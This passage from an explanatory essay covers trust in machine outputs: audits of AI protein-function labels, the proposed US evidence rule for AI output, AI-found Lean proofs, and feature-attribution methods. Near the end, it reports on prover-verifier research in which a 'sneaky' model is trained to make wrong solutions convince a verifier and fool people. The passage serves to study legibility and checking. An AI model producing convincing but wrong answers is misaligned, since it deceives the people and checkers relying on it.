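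The repeated labels look like guesses based on what was common in the training data. The network labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme in bacteria. None of them resembled a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that 8 had other functions; one, for example, helps transport iron.

The hardest case was a protein called YciO. The network predicted that it has the same function as TsaC, a related enzyme that helps modify the molecules cells use to build proteins. The parts of TsaC that carry out the reaction are largely the same in YciO, and YciO did carry out the reaction in a test tube. However, it was about 20,000 times slower than TsaC, and experiments in living cells showed that it does not do TsaC's job. YciO also has a positively charged patch that TsaC lacks, which suggests that its real role involves a different kind of RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and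 colleagues therefore rejected this prediction, although the developers had confirmed it in the laboratory. They accepted one of the remaining two predictions and called the other uncertain.

The audit covered only one network, one bacterium, and proteins that biologists had found hard to identify, so these figures do not show how often the network is wrong about enzymes in general. The reviewers relied on what was already known, so some predictions they judged wrong could turn out to be right. But predictions about hard-to-identify proteins are the most useful ones for a store, because it already has answers for the easy ones.

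de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also tried LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For correct predictions, a few residues stood out, often ones known to matter for the reaction. For wrong predictions, hardly any did. This suggests that an explanation could warn users about a bad answer even if it told them nothing about the right one. However, the researchers compared averages for predictions they had already judged, and did not test whether the method would catch errors in new ones.

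### How a wrong label spreads

Biologists had this problem before they used neural networks. Programs have long copied function labels from one protein to others with similar sequences, although similar proteins can do different jobs. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite research that found such copying had mislabeled up to 80 percent of the proteins in a family, and that the errors had increased over time.

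A model trained on a protein database can learn its errors and still appear accurate when checked against it. Suppose a family has two groups, A and B, with different functions, and experiments have established the function of only two proteins in group B. A model then wrongly assigns group A's function to 1,000 other proteins in group B, and the database accepts the labels. Developers train the next model on all 1,002 labels. If it learns to give every protein in group B the wrong function, it will agree with the database on 1,000 of the 1,002 proteins in that group, or 99.8 percent, and will appear to be wrong only on the two whose function is known from experiments.

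ProtNLM is exposed to this risk because its training data included names from unreviewed entries. Cleaning the names removes badly written ones, but it can miss wrong names that are well written. Gane says the team has since developed stricter criteria for choosing names.

Evidence tags let developers train and test models only on labels with experimental support, but they would then have far fewer examples. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates ranging from less than 0.5 percent to 15 percent for the share of UniProt proteins with any link to experimental data. A reasonable compromise would be to train on all the labels but test only on experimental results that the model has not seen.

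The labels also spread to other databases. MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, has made files of ProtNLM's names for maize genes. The file names identify the model, so anyone who downloads the files can see where the gene names came from. If a researcher copies one of those gene names into a paper without mentioning ProtNLM, readers may take it for an established fact.

### Where confidence and provenance are enough

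Of the five things a store needs from every entry, the two databases differ most on a meaningful measure of confidence. For shapes, the AlphaFold database largely succeeds without explanations. Scientists have determined many protein structures by experiment, so they can check how often AlphaFold is wrong at each level of confidence. They can also detect a conflict by comparing a prediction with an experimental structure, without knowing why the network put an atom in a particular place. They have far fewer reliable answers for checking predicted names and functions, especially for the proteins that most need a prediction.

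Scope is also a bigger problem for names, because ProtNLM names proteins that UniProt's other methods could not, and many of them may be unlike anything the model learned from. UniProt does not welcome every prediction, though. Bateman and colleagues report that all the entries in a competition to predict where proteins bind metals contained many false positives. They were more optimistic about using programs from a later competition on protein function.

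Provenance helped researchers find outdated structures. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaFold's 20,504 full-length human structures, which used sequences from April 2021, with UniProt's June 2025 release and found 631 conflicts. *3DSeqCheck* reports that the sequence had changed in 515 of these, and that UniProt had made the other 116 entries redundant. AlphaFold may have predicted the structures of the old sequences accurately, so a high pLDDT would not have revealed the problem.

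The AlphaFold database has since caught up with that release. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list about 65.7 million structures added and 39.3 million removed. Another 175 million had unchanged sequences, so the database kept the old structures but relabeled them from version 4 to version 6. The new label could mislead users who assume that AlphaFold has made a new prediction.

Recording that a network produced the label would not have exposed the mycothiol error, because a label's source does not show whether it is wrong. To find the error, the reviewers needed facts about *E. coli* that were already in other databases. A program could check whether an organism has the other enzymes that a predicted function requires, without anyone having to understand the network. That check would probably have missed the YciO error, because *E. coli* does carry out the reaction that the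 network assigned to YciO.

Both databases are difficult to correct. Curators can delete a wrong name from UniProt, and EMBL-EBI can replace an outdated structure, but neither can recall copies that users have downloaded. A model that has learned from a wrong label may also assign it to similar proteins.

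## The US proposal to hold machine evidence to the expert-witness standard

American courts regularly rely on experts who have not explained every step of their reasoning, and they have detailed rules for deciding which experts a jury may hear. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold a machine's output to the same standard when no expert testifies about it. The proposal resembles the argument for admitting a network to a knowledge store the way one admits a human expert, although in court someone's money or freedom depends on the answer.

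### A way around the expert rules

An expert witness who relies on an AI program in federal court already has to show that the program is reliable, but a non-expert witness may not have to. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

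UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* records the committee's original two-sentence draft. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and a human witness would have to be an expert to say the same thing, the judge may admit the evidence only if it meets the test for expert testimony. The output of basic scientific instruments, such as thermometers, is exempt. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

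The committee's main reason was that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by offering machine evidence without an expert witness. Another rule lets a party prove with a signed statement that a printout came from a particular program, but this does not show that the printout is correct.

### What an expert has to show

The test for experts is in Rule 702. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

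1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Much of the current expert-witness standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case. Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration. Judges should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether standards control its use. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion connected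 to the data only by the expert's say-so.

An expert's testimony can be admitted even if its conclusion is wrong. The judge decides whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony, and the jury decides whether to believe the conclusion.

### Opinion first, basis on request

Under Rule 705, an expert may state an opinion, and the reasons for it, without first testifying to the underlying facts or data. The other side can demand those facts on cross-examination. For example, a toxicologist can tell the jury that an impurity causes mutations without presenting the laboratory results unless a lawyer asks for them.

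Courts accept an expert's conclusion before anyone has fully explained it, but only because someone can question the expert. In most federal cases, the procedural rules also entitle the opponent to a written account of the expert's opinions and the reasons for them before trial.

The Supreme Court protected the right to question the expert in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), where one forensic analyst had tested suspected drugs and another testified about the results. The court held that prosecutors cannot use a substitute to put the absent analyst's statements before the jury as the basis for an opinion, if the analyst made those statements for use in a prosecution. Anyone who testifies about a network's conclusion is a substitute. The developer can answer questions about how the company trained and tested the network, but did not reach the conclusion. A language model can produce answers about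 itself, but they may not be true.

The committee suggests that an opponent could challenge a program's output in other ways, by presenting contrary data or an expert, or by showing that the program had given inconsistent results. Checking for inconsistency is in one respect easier than questioning a person, because a program, unlike a toxicologist, can assess the same impurity a thousand times with one detail changed and without earlier attempts affecting later ones. The committee still regards the lack of cross-examination as a concern, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

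### A network under the four conditions

Suppose a patient sues a drug manufacturer, claiming that the impurity in its tablets caused cancer, and offers the network's output, "mutagenic, 0.87", as evidence.

**Helpfulness.** The network predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. That is relevant to whether the chemical can cause cancer in people, but it doesn't establish that the chemical caused this patient's cancer. The jury would also need evidence of the network's calibration to interpret the 0.87.

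For a network, the requirement of **sufficient data** covers both the description of the molecule and the training data. The committee would have judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, which here means chemicals like this impurity.

**Reliable methods.** The method that has to be reliable is this particular trained network, since the same training procedure produces both good and bad networks. It wouldn't be enough for the patient's lawyers to argue that training neural networks is well understood and widely accepted. But most of the *Daubert* considerations don't require an explanation of how the network works. Researchers can test it on chemicals with known results, publish the tests and report the error rate.

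Reliable application is the hardest condition for an opaque network to meet. A judge can compare what a toxicologist did with what the method requires and notice a skipped step. A network skips no steps, because it carries out the same arithmetic every time, but it may be applying a pattern that does not hold for the molecule in question. The committee instead asks whether anyone has validated the program in circumstances similar enough to the case.

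An error rate alone can't answer that question. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000. If police compare a photograph of the culprit with one suspect found through other evidence, an innocent suspect has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. If they search a database of a million people instead, they can expect about ten false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program matches them too, only about one match in eleven is correct.

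A judge can deal with this because they consider one output, offered to prove one thing. A general-purpose store would usually admit the program once, for every later use, so it could apply the fourth condition only by limiting how the program is used, with limits like those suggested for the pneumonia network.

### When nobody can explain the result

In its note to a revised draft, the committee says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

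The committee compares this with experts who rely mainly on experience. Under a 2000 note to Rule 702, these experts must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. The doctors who could not justify their own rules to MYCIN's researchers might have struggled to do so. For a network, the committee would accept a track record in place of reasons, which is roughly the position Durán and Formanek take on simulations.

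The committee attributes the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves. This is misleading because ordinary training is enough to make a network opaque. A judge who took the phrase literally might think the warning applied only to an exotic kind of AI, when it applies to almost every neural network a party is likely to offer.

### Two disputes over access

Defendants have already asked courts to let them examine programs used against them. The main obstacle in these cases was that a company would not reveal how its program worked.

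Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with high scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company that sold COMPAS treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

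In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the judge had not violated Loomis's right to due process by considering his COMPAS score at sentencing. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public records. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the scores must warn judges that the weighting is secret, that the scores are based on groups, and that nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population.

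Being able to correct the inputs helps, but it would not reveal that the tool gave a factor far too much weight. Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, even in federal court, because the rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing.

*State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2021, concerned evidence of guilt in a murder case. Investigators had found a mixture of several people's DNA and analyzed it with a program called TrueAllele. Programs of this kind calculate a likelihood ratio:

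LR = P(DNA data | the defendant contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed than if the defendant did not, not that the odds of guilt are a million to one. The ratio depends on how the program models things like fragments that fail to show up, so a mistake in the code could change it.

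Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable. Its maker objected that the code was a trade secret and that outsiders could test the program without it. The code had about 170,000 lines, which would take about eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour. The appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related development records under a protective order that would keep them confidential. It noted that errors had been found in other DNA programs.

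### Secret or opaque

Secrecy and opacity can look the same to a defendant, but they need different remedies. A program is secret if its owner will not let people inspect it, and opaque if people who inspect it still cannot understand how it works. A judge can order the owner to disclose a secret program, as in *Pickett*, but no order can make a trained network understandable.

TrueAllele's code is hard to survey because it is long. But people wrote it, and an expert can go straight to the part that handles missing fragments and check it against the published method. An expert could not check a network's weights this way, but getting them would still be useful because the expert could run the network on new cases that the defense chose.

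Secrecy does more harm when a program is also opaque. If nobody can follow the program's reasoning, the case for it rests on tests, and a vendor that prevents outside testing asks the court to trust the tests it chose to publish. Under the committee's draft note, judges should consider whether independent groups have evaluated the system, whether those groups and the opposing party have access to it, for instance through research licenses, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

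Vendors might object that this would force them to reveal valuable secrets. A protective order partly addresses that objection, and a vendor can let outsiders test a program without publishing its code. A store could require similar terms before admitting a network. It has more leverage than a defendant because it can refuse any network that the vendor won't let outsiders test.

### Redundant, or too permissive

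The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May meeting. Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, but not when the witness only ran the program. A few commenters said there was no problem yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

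The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but feared that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule about machine evidence offered without an expert could look like permission to omit the expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right about the law, though an explicit rule might still lead more parties to offer machine evidence without an expert.

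The revised draft partly addresses this concern. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would let judges accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The expert would satisfy the judge before trial but would not necessarily appear before the jury, so jurors might still see the output with no witness to question about it.

Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for a January hearing also objected to the borrowed wording, arguing that readers should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee worried that with separate standards, the rules would depend on whether an expert testified about AI. Its revised draft therefore repeats Rule 702's four conditions and puts the guidance about training data and validation in the note.

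The revision also replaces "machine-generated", which most commenters found too broad, with "artificial intelligence". That removes the need to exempt simple instruments, and the draft instead exempts facts that courts already accept as beyond reasonable dispute. But it defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set. MYCIN would probably qualify, although anyone could read its rules. Including such systems seems reasonable, since readable rules can also be wrong, and the system's owner would find them easier to explain.

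Bellin would use the hearsay rules instead. A witness generally cannot repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, and Bellin would extend this to repeating an AI system's output. The committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to machines, because its purpose is to make the absent speaker available for cross-examination, and a machine cannot be cross-examined. Bellin would therefore change the definition of hearsay and rely on the exceptions to admit trustworthy output. The exception for routine business records depends on how an organization makes and keeps them, and a program's output could meet a similar requirement. The exception for statements against the speaker's own interests would transfer less well, because a program has no interests to damage.

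### Where the proposal stands

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the original draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 16, 2026. On May 7, it agreed that the revised version would need a new round of comments but decided not to start one yet. It wanted specialists in AI and law to examine the draft in the fall and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

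Rule 707 is not among the proposals opened for comment in August, which are listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). In a September report, U.S. Courts (2026) described the rule as under "continued consideration". According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the committee met again in Boston on October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI. At the end of 2026, federal judges still have to apply the existing rules when the witness is the person who ran the machine.

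## Machine-checked proofs found by AI

Judges have to decide whether to trust a machine's output partly because jurors cannot check it themselves. In mathematics, however, a fairly small program can check a whole proof, so nobody needs to trust its author. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous results before people understood the proofs.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

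A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a complete theorem and its proof can take two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the theorem that, for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof, which pairs the second half of h with the first half, in that order.

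Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as other programming languages treat 7 as an object of the type "integer". A part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. Here it finds that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ proves "q and p". This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the second line were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the pair would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

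People seldom write out every step of a longer proof. Other parts of Lean, or an AI system, can fill in the steps, and a bug in them does no harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer and the axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which exposes gaps in the proof or extra assumptions. Anyone who doubts the kernel can check the proof with another one, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes for an earlier set of OpenAI results.

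A shared library can therefore accept a theorem regardless of who or what wrote its proof, and the author's success rate hardly matters. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received. A diagnostic program with that record would be useless, but a wrong proof wastes only computing time if the kernel rejects it.

A proof's length also matters less when a machine checks it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person would need about 870 working years to read the proof at ten lines an hour, the rate used above for TrueAllele's code.

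### Unique Games

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls an iconic question about how hard problems are.

Suppose you have to give each of many unknowns a value from 0 to 6. Every rule concerns two of them, such as "x − y leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7". Once you choose x, the rule allows only one y, which is why the conjecture has "unique" in its name. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by trying each value for one unknown and following the rules to the others. But the conjecture says, roughly, that if there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell whether some choice satisfies 99 percent of the rules or no choice satisfies even 1 percent. A fast method for an NP-hard problem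 would give fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that almost none of the new proofs had apparently been understood by any human yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central construction was for, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

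Within weeks, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) used AI readings to identify the proof's main new device, a way of encoding answers so that random noise rarely changes an honest answer but exposes the dishonest ones the proof has to rule out. Specialists can start from a description like this, but it is still far from an understanding of the whole argument.

Only some manuscripts in the release have certificates. Xie initially labeled the main result as formalized in 19 of 38 prominent families. For the others, readers have to check the argument themselves. A store should therefore attach each certificate to a single theorem, and not treat it as a reason to trust everything else the same model wrote.

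### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time of at least 2^(cn).

OpenAI's system proved it false. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as:

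(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The last exponent divided by n is log log n / √log n, up to a constant. This ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it equals 1 when n is 65,536, where the algorithm is no better than trying every choice, and it reaches one half only when n is about 10⁷⁷. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis but is not a practical way to solve such formulas.

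张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the model found the refutation on October 16 and that the Lean version was finished the next day. The Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the paper. That bound is still enough to refute ETH, but anyone who uses the stronger one has to rely on the written argument.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who introduced ETH in 1999, agreed to lead a team with Ryan Williams to examine and explain the result. They asked people not to treat their involvement as certification, because others needed to be able to reconstruct the result, question it and build on it, which the kernel cannot do for them.

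This time, people understood the result quickly. Two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of weaker bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem, but the main ideas were their own.

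Hundreds of papers had used ETH to argue that other problems are hard, such as that finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. Those conclusions have lost their support, but Computational Complexity points out that they may still be true. With a record of dependencies like the archigraph's, an editor could find all the entries that assumed ETH and mark those entries as open again rather than false.

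### Yang–Mills and the wording of a theorem

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model wrote a proof on September 9, and the formal version was ready on October 16. The proof solves part of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other part, the "mass gap", is still open.

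OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee withheld the material while checking it. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) were still comparing the definitions in Lean with the standard ones. By November 25, they had finished with this first proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they write that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

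The formal theorem alone was a bit too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. For example, suppose someone announces a prime number greater than 100, but the formal theorem says only that there is an *odd* number greater than 100. The kernel will accept the proof, even though 105, which isn't prime, would also satisfy the theorem. If the number in the proof is 101, the announcement is still true, but someone has to write a stronger test to show it. The committee wrote stronger tests for the Yang–Mills construction, and it passed.

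Checking the wording of a formal statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. For the earlier OpenAI results, noze counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. But each statement depends on definitions, which can be misleading. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because no natural number is negative. Someone who forgets this can misread a correct theorem about subtraction. A store that answers questions in ordinary English would face this problem with every query, since it would have to match the user's words to the right formal statement.

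### Correct, but not illuminating

Long before AI wrote proofs, people could check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls working through a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985 until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

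AI proofs may make this more common. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites studies which found that such proofs are verbose and keep returning to local details. It also compared what proofs of the same propositions cited, and found that AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs, where readers presumably most need help.

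A checked proof at least gives people something reliable to simplify. The Komlós conjecture says that if you have any number of vectors of length at most 1, you can add or subtract each one so that every coordinate of the total stays below a fixed constant. After AI helped to prove it, further work lowered the constant from about 7.5 to 6.9, and other researchers found that they could drop much of the advanced mathematics if they did not need the best constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) bases its exposition on an elementary proof by Karingula and Lovett. Here researchers started from a certificate or first proof and worked towards an explanation, much as they can start an experiment from a correct prediction. The chess study below tests whether people can also learn directly from the knowledge stored in a model.

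The kernel also cannot check who deserves credit. Gross's committee found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, and Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns in the October release. A Lean file records which theorems a proof uses but not where its ideas came from, so people have to add that provenance to a knowledge store. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations and writing in future releases.

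### A certificate for a historical claim

Some claims outside mathematics are also hard to discover but easy to check. Many websites and devices sign data using elliptic curves from a US standard adopted in 2000. Each curve came from running a 160-bit number, or seed, through a scrambling function. Anyone could confirm that a seed produced its curve. But the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

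In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had worked out in under half an hour where the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Human searchers had been looking for a joke phrase because an agency employee remembered one. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

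You can check the answer without understanding how the model found it, by running the generator from the recovered starting value and comparing the output with the published seeds. A match by coincidence is practically impossible. If the clock counted seconds, trying every second in a decade would mean about 315 million attempts, and the chance that any of them would produce a particular 160-bit seed by luck would be less than 1 in 10³⁹.

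The match means the agency had far fewer possibilities to choose from than if it could have picked any seed, so a backdoor is now much less plausible. Someone could still have chosen a convenient starting time.

### Answers without a certificate

Most entries in a general-purpose store cannot be certified this way. Lean could check that "this impurity is mutagenic" follows from a set of rules about amino groups, but not that the rules are true of real bacteria. It could check MYCIN's chains of rules in the same limited way. Users can check a forecast only by waiting for the outcome. AlphaFold's confidence scores are a weaker substitute because they indicate how accurate similar predictions tend to be, but not whether a particular prediction is right.

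Developers can still train a model to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for *wrong* solutions that convince the verifier.
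3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and becomes harder to fool.

The researchers had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. With the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people working under time pressure got better at judging its solutions, although only the small verifier had checked them during training. The prover still solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers.

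People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The same method can therefore produce a model that is good at making wrong answers look right, and a user who sees only a convincing solution cannot tell whether the sneaky prover wrote it. Lean's kernel does not have this weakness, because no style of writing makes it accept an invalid step. This training method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, which are plentiful in school mathematics but much scarcer for the functions of unfamiliar proteins or the risks of sending a patient home.

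## Feature attributions put to the test

When an answer has no certificate, software can still compute a *feature attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Attributions are popular because they work on almost any model and fit in a small chart. Researchers have tested whether the scores describe the network correctly and whether people who see them make better decisions.

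### Dividing the credit

Suppose the mutagenicity network returns 0.9 for an impurity that contains an aromatic amino group (A) and a nitro group (B). A chemist deletes one or both groups from the molecule's description and reruns the network, which returns 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.1 with neither. The chemist wants to know how much each group contributes to the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

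One method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model to the results. It looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *f* is the network, *z* is an altered copy of the input *x*, and *z′* lists which parts of *x* the copy keeps. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies closer to *x*, so *g* only has to be accurate near *x*. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for instance by limiting how many words the explanation can mention.

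If LIME weighted the chemist's four results equally, the best weighted sum would be 0.05 + 0.5A + 0.3B, where A and B are each 1 if that group is present and 0 if not. This formula is off by 0.05 for every version of the molecule, giving 0.85 instead of 0.9 for the real one. LIME can measure this misfit, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user.

LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy on test data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. As with the asthma rule, testing on more data from the same source could not reveal the problem.

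Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. You add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the rise that each one brings:

- A adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.1 to 0.5) and 0.6 if it comes second (0.3 to 0.9), so it receives 0.5.
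- B adds 0.2 if it comes first (0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 if it comes second (0.5 to 0.9), so it receives 0.3.

The two scores add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise. For *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of features other than *i*, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

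Lundberg and Lee showed that, once you have decided how to represent a missing feature, only the Shapley value formula has three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Calculating the scores exactly is usually impossible. The 46 findings in the pneumonia records would give about 70 trillion combinations, so programs estimate the scores from a sample. A network also needs a value for every input, so the software fills in "missing" values from other cases. To save computation, it often ignores which values occur together, so it might run a hospital model on a record of a pregnant 86-year-old.

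*Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient alone can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although that input caused the whole rise. The method therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x′*, such as a black image, to the actual input *x*:

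IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this example, it correctly gives the input a score of 1. The scores also add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output.

Even so, the two methods can disagree. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and these are 1 and 3 with baselines of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that integrated gradients was unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplied new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. But the chemist can't learn from any set of conditions what a score measures. For example, A's Shapley value is 0.5, yet deleting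 A from the molecule lowers the output by 0.6.

### Scrambling the network

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects, produces a similar picture without using the network at all, so a map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing without showing what the network relied on.

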